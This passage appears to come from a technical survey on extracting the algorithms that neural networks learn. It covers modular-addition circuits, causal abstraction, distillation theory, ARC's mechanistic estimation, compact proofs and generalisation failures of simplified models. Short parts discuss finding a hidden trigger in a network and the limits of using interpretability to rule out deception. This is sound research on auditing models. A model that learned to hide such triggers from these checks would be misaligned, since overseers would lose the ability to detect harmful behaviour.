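When all but one of its circles were removed, the equal-attention network's accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it failed completely on sums where the two numbers differed by certain amounts, as the Pizza procedure predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% of sums right, while the ordinary network needed only three to get them all right.

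Distance irrelevance uses only the network's output scores, so anyone who could see those scores could have measured it without access to the internals. The two networks give the same answer for every input, but their scores differ.

A good fit to one formula is limited evidence that a network uses it, because another formula may also fit well. For each isolated circle in the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the scores, but the Clock formula accounted for 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that, in artificial data, Clock-type functions explained 81% of the variance in pure Pizza scores and Pizza-type functions explained the same share in pure Clock scores. A better test is whether adding the Pizza functions to the Clock functions improves the fit. In that paper's trained networks, adding them raised the share of variance explained by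 at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for pure Pizza scores.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that had learned the task perfectly represented numbers on circles, and the paper does not establish how the rest add.

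### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes whether the Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms. It argues that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. In the Pizza network, for instance, one group of units responds similarly to numbers about four apart, so it narrows down the answer but doesn't determine it. Other groups have different spacings, and only the correct answer is consistent with all of them. The paper finds the same pattern in the Clock network.

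Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the networks released by Zhong and colleagues and examined whole groups of units together. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, the inputs to a group of first-layer units formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. The units in both networks also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, neither of the two measures always separated the architectures.

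The two architectures still differed somewhat. Gradient symmetricity separated them fairly well, and a few units in the ordinary-attention networks responded directly to the sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention doing a small part of the multiplication. They also found a third arrangement in networks that receive the two vectors side by side rather than added. The inputs to the units in these networks formed a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. Such networks score high on distance irrelevance, so a high score rules out a pure Pizza but doesn't establish a Clock. That limit applies to the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which all scored between 0.976 and 0.990.

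The networks share an algorithm if "the algorithm" means combining several circles to single out one answer, but they differ by degrees if it means the operation that combines the two vectors. Both descriptions fit the measurements, so the dispute is partly about how much detail an algorithm should include.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define precisely when a network implements an algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and a map translates the network's hidden states into values of these variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing a hidden state and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the variables.

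Researchers usually use interchange interventions to test whether part of a network's hidden state corresponds to a variable $V$ in an algorithm. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace that part of the hidden state with its value on another input, the source. If the part corresponds to $V$, the network's output should match the algorithm's output on the base with $V$ set to its value on the source. Interchange accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the outputs match.

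Suppose a network computes $(a + b) \times c$. It might add $a$ and $b$ first, or it might compute $a \times c$ and $b \times c$ and then add them. The base input is $(a, b, c) = (1, 2, 3)$, for which the answer is 9, and the source input is $(4, 5, 2)$.

- If the network adds first and we replace $a + b$, which is 3 in the base, with its value in the source, 9, the output should be 9 × 3 = 27.
- If it multiplies first and we replace $a \times c$, which is 3 in the base, with its value in the source, 8, the output should be 8 + 6 = 14.

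The variable need not be stored in a single hidden unit. Let $s = a + b$, and suppose that two hidden units hold $h_1 = s + c$ and $h_2 = s - c$. The rest of the network computes $(h_1^2 - h_2^2)/4$, which equals $s \times c$. The hidden state is (6, 0) for the base and (11, 7) for the source. Replacing only $h_1$ gives 30.25 and replacing only $h_2$ gives −3.25, and neither output fits either algorithm. But if we change coordinates to $s$ and $c$, replace $s$ with its source value, 9, and change back, the hidden state becomes (12, 6) and the output is 27, as the algorithm that adds first predicts.

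The change of coordinates is called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search, which Emneby and colleagues used to look for belief states, finds a linear alignment map by training.

### Many explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) asked whether such tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. It was small enough for an almost exhaustive search, which they carried out in two ways.

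Researchers found 85 parts of a neural network that can each compute XOR correctly without the rest, after listing every such part. They then looked for ways to describe the units in each part as logic gates, and found about 536 per part, or 45,543 in all.

One unit can have two descriptions. Suppose its value is 0 when both bits are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1.2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count values above 0.3 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 0.8. Both descriptions are correct, because the unit's value is enough to determine the result of either function.

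The other search started from two different formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units that could hold the intermediate values. It found 159 arrangements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each formula.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that reproduced the output.

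These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network, though a network with spare units could well run it twice. XOR is an unusually weak test, since two bits give only four inputs and 16 base–source pairs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to four logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell. Even so, the two XOR formulas are different algorithms, and interchange accuracy could not distinguish between them.

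### Maps that do the network's work

The other objection is that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network implements every algorithm for its task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that every possible output has a hidden state that produces it.

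In the multiplication example, suppose a layer stores $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the later layers add first and then multiply. An alignment map can describe the layer by the coordinates $a \times c$, $b \times c$ and $c$, which contain the same information as long as $c$ isn't 0. For the base (1, 2, 3), they are 3, 6 and 3. Now replace the first coordinate with its value in the source, 8, and change back. The layer then holds 8/3, 2 and 3, and the network computes (8/3 + 2) × 3 = 14. An algorithm that multiplies first would give the same result, even though the network adds first, because the alignment map did the multiplication.

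A linear map could not have done this, because no weighted sum of $a$, $b$ and $c$ equals $a \times c$. With more powerful maps, the network hardly needs to compute anything. Sutter and colleagues tested untrained language models with random weights on sentences such as "After Anna and Ben met, Ben gave a key to", where the next word should be "Anna". Non-linear maps still reached an interchange accuracy of 100% for an algorithm that solves the task. The maps also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that couldn't do the task.

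In an earlier experiment on a simpler task, the first layer was easier to align with the algorithm than later ones. This difference vanished when the experiment was repeated with more powerful maps. The original finding therefore depended on which maps the researchers allowed, as well as on the network.

### Replies

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. The proof then no longer applies, but this restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes don't. Without the restriction, researchers have to decide how complex the maps can be, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do that.

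Their own results suggest a partial answer, since simpler maps became enough for perfect accuracy as a language model's training progressed. A simple map that works on a trained network but not on an untrained one is therefore evidence about what the network has learned, even though a perfect score alone is not. An untrained network is a sensible control for the same reason that Stanton and colleagues compared each student with an unrelated teacher.

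Even a linear map can mislead if researchers judge it by decoding alone, as Emneby and colleagues found with their probes for belief states. Linear maps and interventions therefore work best together, though the XOR results show that several algorithms may still fit the evidence from both.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether we should want a single explanation. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions.

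This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the two formulations agree on every prediction, whereas two explanations of a network may agree only on the tests researchers have run. In the XOR example, the network may still work after the unit that one explanation identifies as the AND gate is removed, because another part takes over. Someone who wants to repair or disable a behaviour needs an explanation that correctly predicts the effects of such changes.

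Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests for anyone who wants a unique explanation. One is to require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for leaving any part out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favour of a completely different one just because it involves an extra unit.

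### Why fixed weights leave the algorithm open

Exact outputs can determine a network's weights, and the weights determine every hidden state on every input and the result of every intervention. The algorithm can still be in doubt, because naming one also requires choosing how to group hidden states into variables. In the network that stores $a$, $b$ and $c$, we could know every weight and the hypothesis that it multiplies first could still get a perfect score, because we had allowed the map from hidden states to variables to do the multiplying.

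Recovering a ReLU network's weights leaves the order and scale of its units undetermined. This doesn't affect any explanation of the network, because reordering or rescaling the units doesn't change which inputs activate each one. Calling a unit OR rather than AND matters more, because it changes the explanation even though the weights stay the same.

The Clock and Pizza networks are also consistent with the theorems. They agree on the correct answers to 3,481 sums, but the theorems require exact scores for any vectors an investigator chooses. Even the scores for the ordinary sums were enough to tell the two networks apart.

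Many practical questions don't depend on which description of the algorithm researchers choose. For example, they can check whether a network becomes unreliable when two numbers are nearly opposite on its circles by measuring its scores for those sums. The choice matters more when an explanation has to predict something nobody has measured. Such predictions are easier to test if researchers specify the variables, the permitted maps and the interventions in advance, because it is then much harder to fit an explanation to results they have already seen.

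## How much data each approach needs

Testing an explanation's predictions takes data, and rare errors take the most. Suppose an extracted model and its target network disagree on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent random inputs all miss the disagreement is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. To bring that chance down to 5%, we need

$n = \dfrac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \dfrac{3}{p}$.

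A disagreement that occurs once in a million inputs therefore has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about three million random inputs. By the same rule, if 10,000 random inputs reveal no disagreement, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. Estimating a one-in-a-million rate to within about 10% takes far more data, because it requires around 100 disagreements and therefore about 100 million inputs.

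### What queries and weights can save

Suppose a network reads 100 bits and disagrees with the extracted model only when 20 particular bits have particular values, as a secret trigger might require. They disagree on one random input in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Choosing the inputs hardly helps us find the first disagreement, because an input with 19 of the 20 bits right looks the same as one with none right. Once we have found one, we can identify the whole trigger in 100 queries by flipping each bit in turn and seeing which flips make the disagreement disappear.

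Querying the network reduces the data needed more when we have a guide for choosing the queries, such as the proposed automaton in the guided tests on the Tomita languages. Exact numerical outputs can also be very informative, which is why a few thousand queries can determine an attention head.

If we have the weights, we might not need to run the network. For example, a hidden unit might have a weight of 1 for each trigger bit that must be 1, −1 for each that must be 0, and 0 for the other 80 bits, with a bias that lets it switch on only when all 20 trigger bits match. We could work out both the trigger and its probability from these numbers. Trained networks are rarely this simple, but reading their weights can still reduce the amount of data needed.

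### PAC-distillation

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gives a framework for comparing these costs. It adapts a standard definition from learning theory, in which PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm PAC-distils a class of source models $F$ into a class of simpler models $G$ if, for every source model $f$ and every distribution of inputs $D$, it finds a model $g$ in $G$ such that

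$P_{x \sim D}[\,g(x) \neq f(x)\,] \leq \epsilon$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The quantity on the left is one minus the fidelity.

In ordinary PAC-learning, the learning algorithm gets random inputs and their labels. In PAC-distillation, it gets random inputs and the source model itself, including the weights if the model is a neural network. Distillation can't be harder than learning from scratch, since the algorithm can run the model to label the inputs. Distillation is trivial if $F$ and $G$ are the same class, because the algorithm can return the model it was given.

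Boix-Adserà proved that distillation often needs very few samples. If $G$ can match every model in $F$ as closely as we like, and both classes are countable, a number of samples proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ is enough, however complicated the models are. The algorithm already has $f$, so it needs samples only to identify which inputs are common. Apart from the constant, this is the same as the three-million formula, and the random tests that replace equivalence queries in L* follow a similar one.

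But the theorem doesn't bound computing time, and it doesn't cover students that can only approximate the network. Finding the best such student can take many more samples, and for some classes no finite number is enough.

### Recovering a decision tree from hidden states

The kind of access we have to the network matters most for computing time. Suppose the network's output depends on only five of its 100 input bits. Two inputs with different outputs must differ in at least one of those five. We can query an input halfway between them, changing half of the bits where they differ, then keep whichever pair still has different outputs and repeat. Seven queries narrow the difference to a single bit that matters. After finding all five bits this way, we need the network's outputs for only the 32 combinations of their values. Learning the same function from noisy random examples should take on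 the order of $100^5$, or ten billion, operations if a widely held conjecture is right.

Decision trees are harder. The table gives the best methods that Boix-Adserà reports for a tree with $s$ nodes and $d$ input bits.

| Access | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Random labelled examples | About $d^{\log s}$, and the tree found may be much too large |
| Chosen queries | NP-hard in general; faster than random examples for uniformly random inputs, but still not polynomial |
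| Hidden states that represent the tree linearly | Polynomial for uniformly random inputs |

The last row depends on an assumption about how the network represents the tree. Every path from the root of a tree corresponds to a condition, such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 17 is 0". Let $\varphi(x)$ be the vector of all the network's hidden values on input $x$. The assumption is that for every such condition there is a weight vector $w$, of length at most $\tau$, for which $w \cdot \varphi(x)$ is 1 if $x$ meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then works as follows:

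1. Start with the empty condition, which every input meets.
2. For each condition on the current list, train a linear probe to predict from the hidden values whether an input meets it. Discard the condition if no probe with small enough weights succeeds.
3. Extend each surviving condition by one more test. With 100 bits, "bit 3 is 1" has 198 extensions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the conditions are as long as the tree is deep.
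5. Use the network's answers on sampled inputs to estimate how strongly each condition favours "yes" or "no". Then assemble the tree that agrees with the network most often.

Step 2, deciding which partial paths to extend, needs little data when the hidden states are available. Outputs alone may not show which paths to extend. For example, if the answer is whether bits 3 and 17 differ, exactly half of the inputs get a "yes" whichever value bit 3 has, so bit 3 looks as irrelevant as bit 50. TREPAN would have the same difficulty with the even-number-of-1s task. Under the assumption, "bit 3 is 1" can be read from the hidden states before its effect on the answer is visible.

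Other conditions may be readable too, so Boix-Adserà had to prove that only a limited number can pass the probe. On uniformly random inputs, the number of conditions with $k$ tests that can pass is at most $2^{3k+4}\tau^2$ times the average squared length of $\varphi(x)$. A probe can still succeed on information that the network doesn't use, as happened with the belief probes of Emneby and colleagues. Here that only adds computing time, because step 5 chooses among the conditions that passed by their agreement with the network's outputs.

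The full theorem applies to binary inputs and a network that exactly computes a tree with $s$ nodes and depth $r$. If the network has $m$ hidden values and $\varphi(x)$ has length at most $B$, the running time is polynomial in $d$, $m$, $s$, $2^r$, $\tau$, $B$, $1/\epsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. The number of samples is polynomial in $s$, $1/\epsilon$, $\log(d/\delta)$ and $\log(\tau B)$. The factor $2^r$ disappears from the running time if the inputs are uniformly random, but it remains for other distributions, so a deep, thin tree can still take exponential time.

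Boix-Adserà tested a version of the algorithm that kept a fixed number of the best conditions in each round. The test networks were trained to imitate random trees over 100 bits, with five trees of each depth.

| Depth | Conditions kept per round | Accuracy of the five extracted trees | Probes | Share of all possible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% for all five | 2,141 | 10.7% |
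| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% for four, 97% for one | 539,362 | 0.02% |

Half a million probes is a lot of computation for a tree with at most 32 leaves, though an exhaustive search would need about 2.5 billion. The test was also favourable, because a small tree was certain to exist. On a network trained on real data, the algorithm could fail because no small tree matches the network or because the network doesn't represent the tree's conditions linearly.

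### Estimating accuracy without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, uses random sampling as a benchmark for how well we understand a network. If we understand why a network does well, we should be able to use its weights to estimate how well it does, at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) conjectured that such an estimate always exists and called this the matching sampling principle. For trained networks, the estimator may need information about the training run as well as the final weights.

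ARC requires the estimate to be "mechanistic". Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that a mechanistic method never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Such a method can't infer that a network makes few errors overall because it made few on 100 random inputs, or that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated on 100 inputs. ARC is interested in rare but catastrophic behaviour, which may never appear in a sample.

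The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of very small trained networks (8 to 1,408 parameters) on which people can try to extract the learned algorithm. The best-studied are recurrent networks that take a list of random numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Hidden units | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
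| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Complete, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Nearly complete, and about as efficient as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial, with no estimate that matches sampling |

In a list of two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect two-unit network for this by hand. After it reads $x_0$ and $x_1$, one unit holds $x_1 - x_0$ if that is positive, and the other holds $x_0 - x_1$ if that is positive. Whichever unit is on gives the answer. The trained network does nearly the same thing. It compares $a_0 x_0$ with $a_1 x_1$, where the values of $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions the comparison always gives the right answer. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. The geometry gives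 an error rate of about

$\dfrac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \dfrac{1}{13{,}000}$,

which is very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would need about 39,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one error.

ARC also judges an explanation by how many bits of coincidence it leaves unexplained. For this network, the explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in the easy regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection training applied, so it calls the network fully understood.

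Checking regions one by one soon becomes impossible as networks grow. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. In the 432-parameter network, researchers looked for units with a recognisable role and found five. The first holds the largest number before the latest one, and the second holds how much the latest number exceeds it. After 3, 1, 5, they hold 3 and 2, which add up to the running maximum, 5. The first unit stores this sum at the next step. The third holds how much the running maximum exceeds the latest number. The last two hold similar differences, but for a maximum that leaves out one of the recent numbers. Most of the other 11 units have too many connections to separate in this way.

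This partial account was good enough to design a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but not to predict the trained network's accuracy. Sampling 10,000 lists estimates that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and takes about 29 million multiplications, or 2,900 per run. ARC says that matching sampling on this trained network would be "a major research breakthrough".

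One reader has since proposed that the network encodes positions by moving its hidden state along a spiral as it reads the list. In this account, the angle of the hidden state gives the position, and a smaller shift shows whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. Another commenter asked whether this could yield an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader replied that it was close and had begun to treat the network as a series of linear steps, but gave no estimate to compare with sampling.

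### Networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. If a ReLU unit's input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. This formula requires no sampling, whereas averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs gives the value only to within about 0.006. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole feedforward networks. Its method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages and correlations of the hidden values layer by layer, along with higher-order statistics that describe departures from a normal distribution.

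They proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In networks 256 units wide, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

The advantage is greatest for rare events. When a probability is below $1/N$, estimating it from $N$ samples is worse than guessing zero. The method of Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of events that occur once in 570,000 inputs with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling would need over six million inputs to do as well.

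They also distilled a random teacher network into a smaller student without running either on any input, by adjusting the student's weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This took slightly more computation than ordinary distillation. They suggest this was because the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the student's weights stopped being random as it learned.

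That limitation is the main obstacle to using the method on real networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, because each step of training still has to be handled. Extraction matters only for trained networks, so AlgZoo is currently the more relevant evidence, and there the method of explanation has not progressed beyond a few dozen parameters.

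### Beating sampling without understanding

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to find better estimates for random networks by any method. The first phase used networks 32 layers deep. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the entries. The best published approaches ran the networks on inputs chosen to spread evenly in all directions. In one team's tests, the mean squared error was 2.36 times as high with random inputs as with evenly spread ones, and 7.94 times as high with the team's mechanistic method.

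Depth may be the reason. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width. That ratio was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) specifies 16 layers of 1,024 units for the second phase.

The contest also shows a weakness in the test of understanding, because evenly spread inputs beat random ones but reveal nothing about how the network works. The test therefore depends on requiring the estimate to be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. ARC had hoped to avoid this problem by proving that some mechanistic estimate always does strictly better than random sampling, which might have let researchers search for estimates by performance alone. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported in December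 that this stronger conjecture is very likely false, after an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture. The counterexample doesn't affect the matching sampling principle, which only requires a mechanistic estimate to do as well as random sampling.

### Compact proofs

A proof gives a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy, unlike an estimate, which can be wrong. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network makes such a proof shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could run each network on all of them and compare the result with shorter proofs.

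The networks give more attention weight to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. The weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. For the input 63, 62, 62, 62, the 63 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 62s share the other 47%, so the copied signal is still weighted towards 63.

Each proof consists of a program that computes a bound from the weights and an argument that the bound holds for any weights. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

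| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Separate attention from copying | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof is shorter because it considers only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. There are at most 262,144 of these combinations, and the worst of them limit how badly the model can do on every other input. The third proof does not need to check each combination, because attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

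Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the network. They also found suggestive evidence that, among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) applies this idea to grading explanations in general, by turning each explanation into a program that proves a bound and measuring how tight the bound is and how much computation the program takes.

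The 70.2% bound is far below the true accuracy because a proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten small unexplained terms can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the correct answer leads by 0.8, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof fails. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and consider them a key challenge for the approach, since the worst case can grow quickly as a network gains more parts. ARC's estimates allow unexplained terms to cancel unless there is a known reason for them to line up. These estimates can be much closer to the truth than the bound from a proof of the same length, but they can also be wrong if the terms are connected in a way nobody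 has noticed.

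## Failures on inputs unlike those used for extraction

People often extract a model to predict what a network will do on inputs unlike those used to measure the model's fidelity, such as longer strings or situations that nobody has tested. Behavioural extraction can fail on these inputs because many models fit the same recorded outputs but disagree on other inputs. Internal extraction can fail because it leaves out parts of the network's computation, and a part that has almost no effect on familiar inputs may be essential on others.

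### Simplifying a network that matches brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified the hidden vectors of small transformers and tested the result on unfamiliar inputs. One set of transformers learned to complete strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. The first layer seemed to calculate the nesting depth at each position, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the right bracket.

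An attention head compares query and key vectors to choose where to attend. The researchers collected these vectors from the second layer on 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways. Dimension reduction kept only the few directions along which the vectors varied most, and clustering replaced each vector with the nearest k-means centre. The researchers then ran the network with the simplified vectors and compared its predictions with those of the original network.

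The simplified version, which kept four of 32 dimensions, agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On new patterns the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Agreement was also worse on strings nested more than ten deep, where the original was right about 75% of the time. Clustering produced similar gaps.

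For example, suppose each vector holds two values. The first is 5 at odd depths and −5 at even depths, and the second is 0.1 times the depth. On strings nested at most two deep, the second value accounts for about 0.01% of the variance. Dropping it does no harm there, because the first value already distinguishes depth 1 from depth 2. But in `([{}]`, the next bracket must close the round one, at depth 1. The curly bracket is also at an odd depth and is more recent, so a network without the second value would wrongly predict another `}`.

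The real simplified networks made similar mistakes. They kept track of whether the depth was odd or even but lost some finer detail, and on new patterns they tended to attend to a bracket too far back.

The researchers found a smaller gap in transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest for closing brackets and repeated names. For one head that seemed to copy earlier text, keeping only 16 of 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

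### Features and circuits on other inputs

Much current work on language models uses sparse autoencoders, which describe each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, showed that new kinds of input can rotate the main directions of the hidden vectors away from those the dictionary covers. For example, hidden vectors with two values might have an average squared length on new inputs of 9 along the main direction and 1 perpendicular to it. A one-direction dictionary aligned with the main direction would then miss 1 unit out of 10, while one that is 30° off would miss 3.

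Lim and colleagues realign the dictionary using unlabelled examples of the new inputs. Across several language models, this worked at least as well as retraining the dictionary, but it requires knowing which new inputs to expect. The method keeps the same features active on each input, though the researchers note that those features may no longer mean the same thing.

Such gaps matter for safety claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that failing to find a mechanism for deception in a simplified model does not show that the original lacks one.

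Circuits can also fail on inputs unlike those used to find them. A circuit is a small set of a network's connections that can perform a task with the rest disabled. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found circuits for different versions of the same task and tested each on the other versions. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, then asks about one box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model's performance, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Out of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits transferred to the other version in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

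These failures may occur partly because a model uses different mechanisms for different versions of a task. When Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset, the standard method returned a single circuit that did well on both, and its score did not indicate that it combined two mechanisms.

### Legal turns from an incoherent map

A network can also produce good outputs despite large gaps in what it has learned. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give taxi directions in Manhattan. Each example contained a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. The correct rules form a finite automaton whose state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

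Almost every turn the networks proposed was legal, but a network can achieve this without tracking the state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore compared longer continuations, using two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem:

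- **Compression:** Take two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. Sample 30 continuations from the network after one route, and check that every turn also has a probability above 1% after the other. A single violation counts as failure.
- **Distinction:** Take routes that reach two different states, and find the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the network also allows after only the first route. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct.

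| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | almost 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk network would have scored 100% for compression if the test had compared only the next turn. Low distinction scores are harder to interpret for the other two networks, because a network trained on shortest paths should give a legal but inefficient turn a low probability.

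Vafa and colleagues also built a street map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk network, adding a false street only where a route required one. This map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. A second map, built from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

Detours were a more practical test. At each turn, there was a fixed probability that the researchers would replace the network's choice with a random legal one. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

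| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-path training routes had about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes would include at least one. Since 31% of routes failed, a single detour usually seems to have been enough to cause an illegal turn. The real street map would be an almost perfect model of this network on ordinary routes, but it could not predict these failures.

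The training data seem to explain much of the difference between networks. Random walks visit many situations that shortest paths avoid. The pattern was the same in the board game Othello, where a network trained on random games scored 98% for compression and one trained on championship games scored 0%.

### Inside the taxi network

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagree about the random-walk network. They found a distinct direction in its hidden states for nearly every intersection. When they replaced the direction for the current intersection with the one for another, the network chose the turn that was right for the new location in more than half of the test situations for 94% of intersections.

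They argue that the network represents the map accurately but sometimes fails to track its current position on it. The signal for the current intersection weakens when a route is already long and the destination is still far away, and overlapping signals for other intersections can then make an illegal turn more likely. Such states made up 0.1% of those in ordinary routes but 5.4% of those in the routes used to test the map.

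This also changes what the compression result means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the hidden states correctly showed that both routes had reached the same intersection. The failures came later, during unusual continuations.

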